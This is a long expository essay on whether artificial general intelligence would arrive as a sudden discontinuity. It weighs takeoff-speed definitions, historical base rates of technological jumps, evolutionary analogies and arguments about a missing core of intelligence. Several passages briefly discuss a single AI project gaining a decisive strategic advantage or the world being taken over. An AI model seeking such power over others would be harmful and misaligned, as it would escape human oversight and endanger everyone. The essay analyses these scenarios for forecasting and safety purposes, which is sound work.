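# Whether artificial general intelligence would be a sudden leap for civilisation

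## What does it mean to say that AGI would be a jump?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as a skilled person. Most software is much narrower. For example, a chess engine that beats every human at chess cannot plan a dinner, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does nothing else. Such programs are narrow expert systems, which are very strong in one domain and useless outside it. (In an older, stricter sense, an expert system was a program built from hand-written rules, but the arguments about AGI concern the wider class.) Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, and the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it is called "takeoff".

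Some writers expect civilisation to change abruptly and in kind soon after AGI exists. This is the jump picture, or "hyperspace jump" picture, named after science-fiction ships that leave one place and appear in another without crossing the distance between. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes an "unprecedented radical discontinuity in the history of humanity", which the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans would trigger. People who build AI systems now use similar language. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, has said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His metaphor suggests a gradual climb more than a jump. Axios also explains the singularity differently, as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This claim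 about AI research could be true even if Transpolitica's claim about human history is false, and vice versa.

### When the clock starts

The claim that the change would come soon after AGI exists needs a date for AGI, and people who look at the same evidence disagree about that date. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test whether current generative systems already are AGI, as some claim because the systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. They qualified only under definitions that count task performance. They did not qualify under definitions that require a full human-like profile of abilities or efficiency at learning new skills. Under economic definitions the question stayed open for lack of data on how much labour the systems had replaced.

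The profile definition in that comparison comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities worth ten points each, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning and working memory. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience.

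*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding up the scores, because a plain average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. The choice of average affects whether anyone would see a jump. Suppose a successor to GPT-5 kept all its other scores but earned one point out of ten for long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. That small improvement would raise the plain average from 57% to 58%, but it would raise the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, from zero to about 49%.

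### Fast and sudden are different things

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates the speed of a takeoff from its continuity. Speed is how quickly capabilities improve. Continuity is whether they follow a trend that people could have extrapolated, so a discontinuity is a surprise. All four combinations are possible. A takeoff would be slow and continuous if capabilities grew by a steady percentage for decades, and fast and continuous if they doubled in a year, then in a month, then in a week, along a curve that somebody had predicted. It would be slow and discontinuous if a few unforeseen breakthroughs came with long gaps between them, and fast and discontinuous if such breakthroughs came on top of already accelerating growth.

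People most often overlook the possibility that progress could be both smooth and fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the progress in a model by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for any sensible person to ski down. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The whole change would fit within about four years, the length of many university degrees, without a break in the trend in any single month.

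Many people in this debate call Davidson's kind of scenario a "slow takeoff". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers will predictably take the word to mean that AGI is far off, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier classified takeoffs only by duration. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson's takeoff is moderate on that scale.

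The jump could come in reaching AGI or after it. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, named two hypotheses that the phrase "hard takeoff" combines. The first, sudden emergence, is a discontinuity *to* AGI. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines it as a path of mostly inconsequential systems followed by an abrupt leap to extremely capable ones. The second, explosive aftermath, is a discontinuity *from* AGI. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes it as extremely rapid improvement, up to superintelligence, once the first highly capable system exists. Different kinds of evidence bear on the two hypotheses. Years of visibly useful AI before AGI count heavily against sudden emergence but barely change the likelihood of explosive aftermath.

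*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that if AGI arrives gradually, people can test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board. But the outcome would then emerge from the usual political and economic competition, with nobody able to steer it. If AGI arrived suddenly, people would have little warning.

### Putting a number on a jump

"Abrupt" is too vague to test. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. For example, a long-running rating list of chess programs shows a jump in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. This measure is less objective than it looks, because someone still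 has to judge how to extend the old trend, but it allows chess to be compared with explosives or aircraft.

Measuring jumps in years of progress fails for anything that goes from none to one, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The number of Xootr scooters, for example, made infinitely many years of progress on the day the first left the factory. The group sets such cases aside, which is plainly right for scooters but less clearly so for AGI. The first AGI would also be the first of its kind, so a believer in the jump picture might reply that the method has excluded exactly the event in question. The group answers that a new trait powerful enough to revolutionise the economy ought to show up in some older and broader measure too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems a fair demand, but it also means that whether AGI counts as a jump depends heavily on which measure is chosen.

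Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the world economy instead. Under his test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output finishes doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Even in a "slow" takeoff, then, the world economy would grow faster than it has at any time in living memory.

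The test usefully measures consequences, but it can give opposite results for histories that barely differ. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might advance gradually as a technology and still have no major effect on output until just before it transforms everything. A reply to that post works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, and with ordinary growth in human output the economy had more than doubled, so the test classes the takeoff as slow.

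If AI output instead quadruples every year, the economy's first one-year doubling comes earlier, when AI goes from half of human output to twice as much and total output rises from 1.5 to 3 times human output. In the four years before that, the economy grew by only about 70%, even including ordinary growth. The takeoff is therefore fast by the same test, although neither curve has a kink.

### One history, three graphs

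An even simpler example shows what can make progress look like a jump. An ability score starts at 1 and triples each year. In one case, work below a score of 1,000 is not good enough to use, so nobody outside the laboratory sees any effect until the score reaches that threshold. In the other case, each task has its own threshold, and the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000.

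| Year | Ability score | Tasks in use, one threshold at 1,000 | Tasks in use, thresholds from 10 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 27 | 0% | 14% |
| 4 | 81 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 243 | 0% | 46% |
| 6 | 729 | 0% | 62% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 100% | 78% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 100% | 94% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 100% | 100% |

The ability score rises without a jump, by one year's worth of past progress each year. With a single threshold, all the visible effects appear between year 6 and year 7. An engineer who knew the trend in year 5 could have forecast the crossing about fifteen months ahead, while a member of the public who watched only the effects would have had no warning. With scattered thresholds, the same machine produces the same change over about six years. AI progress is identical in the last two columns, which differ only in whether the tasks that matter become feasible together.

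AI Impacts discusses this possibility under the name of payoff thresholds and compares it to boats, which might improve steadily until one day they can reach the next island. It then gives a reason to doubt that value jumps. If a gun were a hundred times more useful once its bullets went just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach that speed. The buyer would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would not jump even though bullet speed did. The group concedes that this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that people can see the threshold coming and can reach it by spending more. A related point seems stronger. Human workers differ widely in skill, and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task, which favours the right-hand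 column over the middle one.

### The claims inside the picture

What people call the jump is really a bundle of claims:

1. General ability arrives suddenly, after systems of little consequence.
2. The new system absorbs the existing narrow expert systems and so gains all their strengths.
3. One planner working at machine speed beats a society of many slower ones.
4. AI research feeds on itself, so that progress accelerates into an intelligence explosion.
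5. The world changes as fast as the AI does.

Well-known thinkers accept some of these and reject others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the public positions of Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and the view of a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
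| Break in capabilities around AGI, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| World economy afterwards | Ever faster growth, no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster growth, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful AIs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Hanson's column, the economy doubles in weeks or months even though there is no explosion, break or dominant system. Most people living through that would surely call it a jump.

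AGI could arrive suddenly even if AI were not speeding up its own development. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of copying a human brain into a computer, where 99% of the work would probably yield far less than 99% of the ability, so the last piece could bring general intelligence all at once. If each further improvement then became much harder than the last, progress would stall there. Christiano describes the opposite case, in which AI gradually takes over AI research and progress accelerates, but no step is much larger than the one before. AI Impacts notes that an explosion of this kind is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could feel like one.

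An AGI could absorb the abilities of narrow systems, for example by running a chess engine, whether it arrived gradually or overnight. Whether this would produce a *sudden* gain depends on what came before. If weaker general systems already use the same tools, those tools would add little new capability when AGI arrives.

The claim about the single planner also requires one system to be well ahead of the rest. The extreme form of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for one actor to overpower all others. A sudden arrival would help create such a lead, because one project would presumably get there first. An intelligence explosion might not, since all the leading projects could accelerate together. A break isn't strictly necessary either. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks the world could be taken over "without a step change in anything",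 but finds this less likely.

The fifth claim is that the world outside computers would also change quickly. The other four could all be true while factories, clinical trials and legislatures continued at their old speed. These would be bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole process because they do not speed up themselves. There would then be a superintelligence in a data centre while daily life outside it stayed much the same for a time. Rapid change in the world also does not have to come as one event. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats very fast progress as a serious possibility and describes its consequences as a series of separate "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space.

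## How often have technologies and species jumped before?

If technologies almost never leap far above their past trends, anyone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly has to explain what makes it different, whereas no special explanation is needed if such leaps are common. Starting in 2015, AI Impacts spent several years searching the history of technology for them.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers looked for past jumps in technology. They collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching the web for images of abrupt graphs. For the cases they took up, they looked for historical data on whatever the technology should have improved, leaving out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. For the cotton gin,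 which removes seeds from cotton, one measure was how many pounds a person could clean in a day.

The researchers measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged the old trend clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

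People nominated many of these cases because they looked abrupt, so the results can't show how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper bound.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts at first verified only about five jumps that put progress more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, later reported fifteen robust ones, ten of them more than a century ahead. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for this to be strong evidence of a jump. The jump sizes below come mostly from the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated 2020).

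| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
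| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump. Some well-known advances are not among them. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast before doctors could use it widely. The best chess programs never gained more than ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend, although that trend was just two years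 old.

Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Three trends came close to measuring overall value, costs included, and they had none. Three is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because anyone with enough money and determination can build an enormous ship, even if it isn't worth the cost. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years. A jump in one AI test score would therefore be much less surprising than a jump in what AI is worth to the people who use it.

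Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting *A prior for technological discontinuities* from a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies that nobody had chosen for abruptness. Sempere judged, mostly from the encyclopedia entries, that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity somewhere in their history, and guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks. That would leave 4 in 50, which Sempere rounds to 10%. According to a comment from AI Impacts' side, the group had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere had marked as plausible big jumps, and three had held up. At that rate, about five of the 12 would hold up, which again gives roughly 10%.

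### Why the bomb jumped

Several of the ten jumps were slow improvements that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner a few years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend in crossing speed by about six years at most. But a non-stop crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles, and by the time aeroplanes had that range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Grace points out that someone watching the trends could have predicted a similar jump for missiles. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to reach another continent.

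Nuclear weapons are different, and they are the precedent that believers in an AGI jump like best. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The Nagasaki bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives two physical reasons for the jump. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with a wide empty gap between the two. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and improve it. A commenter objected that small nuclear weapons do exist, including an American one with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. But that weapon came after the big ones, and a reply noted that its power per kilogram still looks like that of a nuclear weapon.

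The first nuclear weapons show no jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the price of an additional early bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Including development costs, the nine bombs built by 1946 averaged $111,000 per ton. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is crude, because the TNT figure leaves out everything in a conventional bomb except the explosive, but it gives no sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper per ton. The group's argument about payoff thresholds would predict this, since governments will pay up to the full value of a great leap to get it.

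One contributor to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people measure nuclear weapons by yield per dollar in order to make the discontinuity go away, when what mattered was that physics allowed such a weapon at all. The objection has force, because after 1945 one aircraft could destroy a city, and the price of a ton of TNT doesn't measure that change. So the bomb shows that an important technology can arrive with a jump that matters. In that case, the jump depended on a new source of energy and the lack of a weak version to start from.

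### Could AGI start high?

According to the "starting high" argument, AGI could be a jump because a new kind of thing can begin far up a scale on which nothing had scored before. AI Impacts leaves such first appearances out of its count. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width from albatross-sized flying machines. If width can start high, perhaps something important can too. AGI would be so new in kind that it might be the first thing to score on several scales at once, and if fully developed AGI would be enormously powerful, even the crudest AGI might be powerful.

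AI Impacts knows of no general tendency for technologies that are very important when mature to make bigger jumps when they first appear. In an early count, it had documented jumps from nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and only nuclear weapons were arguably very important. Humans show that general intelligence can exist at a modest level without quickly becoming far superior.

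The atomic bomb is the closest historical example of an important technology that started at a high level of performance, and it did so because a partial bomb was useless. Recent AI counts against expecting the same of AGI, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 were partial versions of AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and people put both to work. Someone who expects a sudden leap can answer that these systems lack the essential ingredient and so are not partial versions at all. But that is a claim about how general ability works, and the history of other technologies cannot settle it.

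A better version of the argument is that machines' skills are uneven. To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at even its weakest skill, and by then it will be far better than people at other things. A car that can drive safely everywhere might be vastly better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that machines seldom replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so a self-driving car will bring no jump in navigation. The group concedes that this reply only applies to skills that a machine can provide while a person is still doing the job, and a computer's reaction speed is of little use while a human is still steering.

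### Humans and chimpanzees

Evolution supplies another precedent, and many people find it more persuasive than any machine. The argument goes like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees parted only a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution.
2. Their brains are much alike. The human brain is three or four times as large, but with few known differences in basic design.
3. Their power over the world is hugely different. Humans have cities, medicine and spacecraft, and chimpanzees do not have even poor versions of these.
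4. So a small step in the design or size of a brain can bring a huge step in results, and AI developers may at some point take a similar step.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, says the gap "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. AI Impacts disputes a cruder argument based only on size, which holds that if tripling a brain did so much, giving an AI more computing power should also bring outsized gains. If extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, it argues, developers would already be using as much as they could get, leaving no room for a sudden leap. Yudkowsky does not base his case on size alone either. The outline in *New report* attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative, to better software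 in the brain.

The dispute is over the fourth premise; hardly anyone disputes the first and third. Christiano's reply to the fourth has been the most influential. He argues that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, not for science or industry, and chimpanzees were doing well enough by that standard. Traits that aren't selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. But AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they should build a useful AI equivalent of a chimpanzee long before they build the equivalent of a human. AI Impacts adds that the right selection should be able to produce humanlike but somewhat less capable agents with chimpanzee-sized brains, which could in principle be tested.

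Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and was only partly convinced. Chimpanzees have good memories and decent social skills, but they lack culture, meaning the language, teaching and accurate imitation that let each generation build on the last. No other species has evolved much culture, despite its usefulness. Evolution may not have selected for it, because a talent for language doesn't help an animal until others have it too. That would support Christiano. But culture may instead be nearly worthless until a species can copy skills reliably, and then quickly become valuable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes down a chain of about ten learners before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is about twenty long. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so the last few improvements in copying matter far more than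 the first few, whatever evolution was selecting for.

A commenter objected to the copying argument because some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. A species that slowly gets better at imitation would pass the threshold for one skill after another, so the number of skills in its culture might grow gradually even if each skill arrives abruptly. The earlier table of AI tasks with scattered thresholds shows the same effect. Ngo accepted that the copying argument was not conclusive, but thought it mattered more where some skills depend on others.

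Ngo also doubted the other half of Christiano's reply. He argued that researchers may want useful AI and still spend years looking in the wrong place while computing power grows, then leap ahead when someone has the right idea. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this misses Christiano's point, which is about what the process selects for, not how clever the process is. A physics student who turns to abstract algebra may improve very quickly, because years of physics built up the necessary skills without anyone testing them on algebra, but the student's progress in physics had no such jump. Shah's distinction seems right, and it leaves Ngo's worry as a separate and weaker argument for a jump. Ngo ended up moving only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

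If culture explains most of the human advantage, the fourth premise is harder to apply to AI. The human leap would then have come largely from a one-time change, when people began passing on what they learned instead of it being lost when they died. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* similarly argues that the leap had causes specific to evolution. Language models already learn from a large part of what humanity has written, so they have made much of that gain before reaching AGI. They could still benefit from passing on skills that nobody has written down, or from sharing what they learn with one another faster than people can.

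Unlike the first humans with language, who had no rivals that could read, plan or keep records, AGI would enter a world that already has science, armies and other AI systems, so the same advantage in ability would give it a smaller advantage in power. But it would start with existing libraries and laboratories, and would not have to invent writing, mathematics or metallurgy, which took humans most of their history. The human precedent may therefore exaggerate how dominant AGI would be and understate how quickly it would begin to affect the world.

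### Farming and industry

Human cultural history also has candidates for a jump. Hanson divides economic history into periods of steady growth. He roughly estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, which is why Hanson expects an economy that doubles in weeks or months. Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from.

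Whether these revolutions were jumps depends on the measure and on how often somebody took readings. If growth had switched overnight from the farming rate to the industrial one, output would not have leapt that day, because only its rate of growth would have changed. With yearly readings, AI Impacts' method would show 67 years of progress at the old rate in the first year, a discontinuity of 66 years. With a reading every 15 years, it would show a thousand years of progress and a discontinuity of 985 years. With monthly readings, it would show less than six years, too little to report.

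An overnight switch would count as fast by Christiano's test, if we stretch its periods of one and four years to fit slower growth. The first doubling at the new rate would take 15 years, and in the 60 years before it the economy would have grown by only about 4%. But the real revolutions took generations to spread. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On such a curve there are no separate revolutions, and a four-year doubling always comes well before a one-year doubling, so growth would be slow by Christiano's test until the curve heads to infinity.

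Hyperbolic growth in real things stops short of infinity, as shipbuilding shows. The size of British warships in the centuries before 1870 also followed something like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, instead of 400. Ships then stopped following the curve, and by many measures nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

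Technological revolutions may more often change the rate of growth than cause a sudden jump. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, with no clear jump in the number of books. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity of some size. Grace did not measure this carefully, but if the pattern holds, a visible jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards too.

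Some writers place AI in a much longer series. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major evolutionary transitions, including the first cells with a nucleus, the first many-celled organisms, and human language. In these transitions, things that could reproduce alone join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide up the work, and a new way of storing and passing on information holds them together. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the steam engine to the list. He argues that AI is the next transition, a partnership between people and machines.

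Agüera y Arcas thinks that AI became general when developers began training language models to predict text of every kind, and that everything since has been a change of degree. On this view, no future day will divide the world before AGI from the world after it, which is close to the opposite of a sudden jump. Older forms also tend to survive a transition, as bacteria did after more complex cells appeared. AI does not yet fit the definition of such a transition very well, since people can still live and raise children without it, though city dwellers would struggle to do so without electricity. The comparison with biology gives a reason to expect AI to matter enormously, but it helps little in predicting how fast the change will happen, because the earlier transitions had millions of years to play out.

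### How much a base rate can settle

On average, the trends AI Impacts studied had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. For any one measure, that is roughly a 1% chance per decade, and the decade that matters here is the one in which AGI arrives. Sempere raised the estimated chance of a jump for AI from 10% to 30%, but this covers the technology's whole lifetime rather than a decade, and Sempere described the adjustment as unprincipled. AGI's importance alone doesn't mean it must come as a jump, since penicillin and the printing press were important and neither produced a clear one.

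The numbers are less reassuring than they look, partly because a jump in any one of several AI abilities, such as persuasion, hacking or weapons design, might be enough to disrupt the world. If there were twenty such abilities, each with an independent 1% chance of a jump per decade, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be about 18%. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the same breakthrough would probably improve several abilities at once, but it would still be well above 1%.

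The second is that measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in fast-moving fields. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined that a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known ones cost about a hundred million. The computing power that went into AI was growing so quickly that spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. A project that far ahead could alarm every other government, but AI Impacts' method would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

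How far the base rate applies to AGI depends on why jumps are rare. One explanation is that when people can see an advance would be valuable, many of them work towards it and collect the smaller gains along the way, which leaves little for a single leap. That should hold for AI at least as strongly as it did for ships, given how much money companies now spend on it. But jumps may also be rare because most of the physical processes that engineers exploit have no sharp thresholds, and in that case the heights of buildings and the speeds of aircraft are almost no evidence about minds. Someone studying explosives in 1930 would have found centuries of smooth progress, and would have needed nuclear physics to learn that the next step would be a jump.

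The record also reflects the viewpoint of whoever kept the measurements. Another commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. European shipyards had improved their ships in measurable steps over centuries, but people on the Mexican coast saw none of those steps before they encountered the ships in 1519.

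## Would general ability appear all at once?

The atomic bomb was a sudden leap because a partial bomb was useless. Similarly, the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1959 that probably no mechanical brain would be "really useful until it is somewhere near to the critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that also collects much of the evidence against it.

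Good was wrong about language models, which were useful to millions of people while they were far from AGI. Anyone who still expects AGI to appear abruptly has to explain what language models lack. One answer is that they are the wrong kind of machine, because intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found yet. Another is that they have nearly all the necessary parts, but one missing part limits the rest.

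### A simple core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued for a simple core in 2025. He points out that a group of humans can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without a cleverer being keeping them on track. AI could do only pieces of this in 2025, and Byrnes thinks language models will never do all of it, whatever developers add to them. But some algorithm clearly can, because human brains run one.

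Byrnes argues that the cortex's learning algorithm must be fairly simple. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, and those also have to specify the rest of the body. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes takes it to be one general learning method that starts with almost no content. The same design later enabled humans to do science and build rockets, though their ancestors on the savannah needed neither. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. So at least one very powerful learning method exists that AI developers have not found.

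Byrnes thinks language models gain their abilities differently, by learning to imitate human text. This makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to roughly what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a sign language, but he thinks a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. A person can also open a restaurant and learn on the job, whereas developers who wanted a language model to run one might collect the emails and files of many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

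A machine that learned as the brain does could not start by copying human answers, so it would have to reach human understanding from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that level requires very little more. He therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before the new method does anything impressive. Language models make this early stage longer, because a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't.

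Byrnes guesses that superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research once the new method is clearly relevant to AGI. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the gap to last two years at most, and possibly almost no time if a single training run passed both points within the same week. He thinks the machine could learn everything from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. Its training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4 and cost roughly $13,000 at 2025 prices. AI that improves AI might shorten the gap further, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks the method itself will probably be discovered in 5 to 25 years.

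One reply, in the spirit of Christiano's work, is that developers can make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level by making it faster or larger, or by running many copies, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers that slow progress would require a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. But this is weak evidence that no such bottleneck exists, because nobody has designed the machine yet.

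His hardware estimate is also doubtful. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each, an artificial version would need 100 terabytes, around three thousand times the memory of a top gaming card, so the estimate only works if most of that detail is unnecessary. The example of children inventing language is less decisive than it looks. In 2017 researchers put simple neural networks in a shared simulated world with no human language to copy, and the networks developed symbols with consistent meanings.

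The claim about a ceiling matters more, and events since 2025 have weakened it. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this training can reward solutions that no human has written down. Byrnes knew of the technique and predicted that it would not be enough. He mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026. His point about hidden ideas still holds, but there was no human proof of the hypothesis to imitate.

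A defender of Byrnes could say that mathematics is unusually easy to learn by trial and error, since a computer can check a proof but nothing comparable can check a plan for a company. That seems a fair reply, though the ceiling would then depend on which subjects have quick, reliable feedback. Byrnes says he believes language models will never reach superintelligence, but that he isn't arguing for that claim.

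### One missing part

The missing-part argument allows a more favourable view of language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once listed abilities that AI still needed, including understanding language as humans do, accumulating what it learns, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own thinking. If an AI were good at the first three and bad at the fourth, Christiano would expect it to be quite capable already, while Yudkowsky and those who agree with him would expect it to be far less capable than an AI with all four.

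The disagreement is partly about whether an AI's usefulness is the sum or the product of its abilities, a difference like that between the two ways of averaging GPT-5's scores. If it is the sum, improving one weak ability helps only a little, but if it is the product, raising that ability from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the AI nine times as useful. Long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, is an obvious candidate for the weak ability.

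Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, doubts that every component of general intelligence must be present before anything works. He expects developers to build and sell partial versions, filling the gaps with human labour or special-purpose programs until they find something better. A component would therefore seldom be entirely absent. For example, developers already give language models a form of memory by letting them keep notes and search them, which is a poor substitute for learning from experience but much better than nothing. On the multiplying scale, going from 0.1 to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9 means successive increases of 3, 2 and 1.5 times instead of a single ninefold leap.

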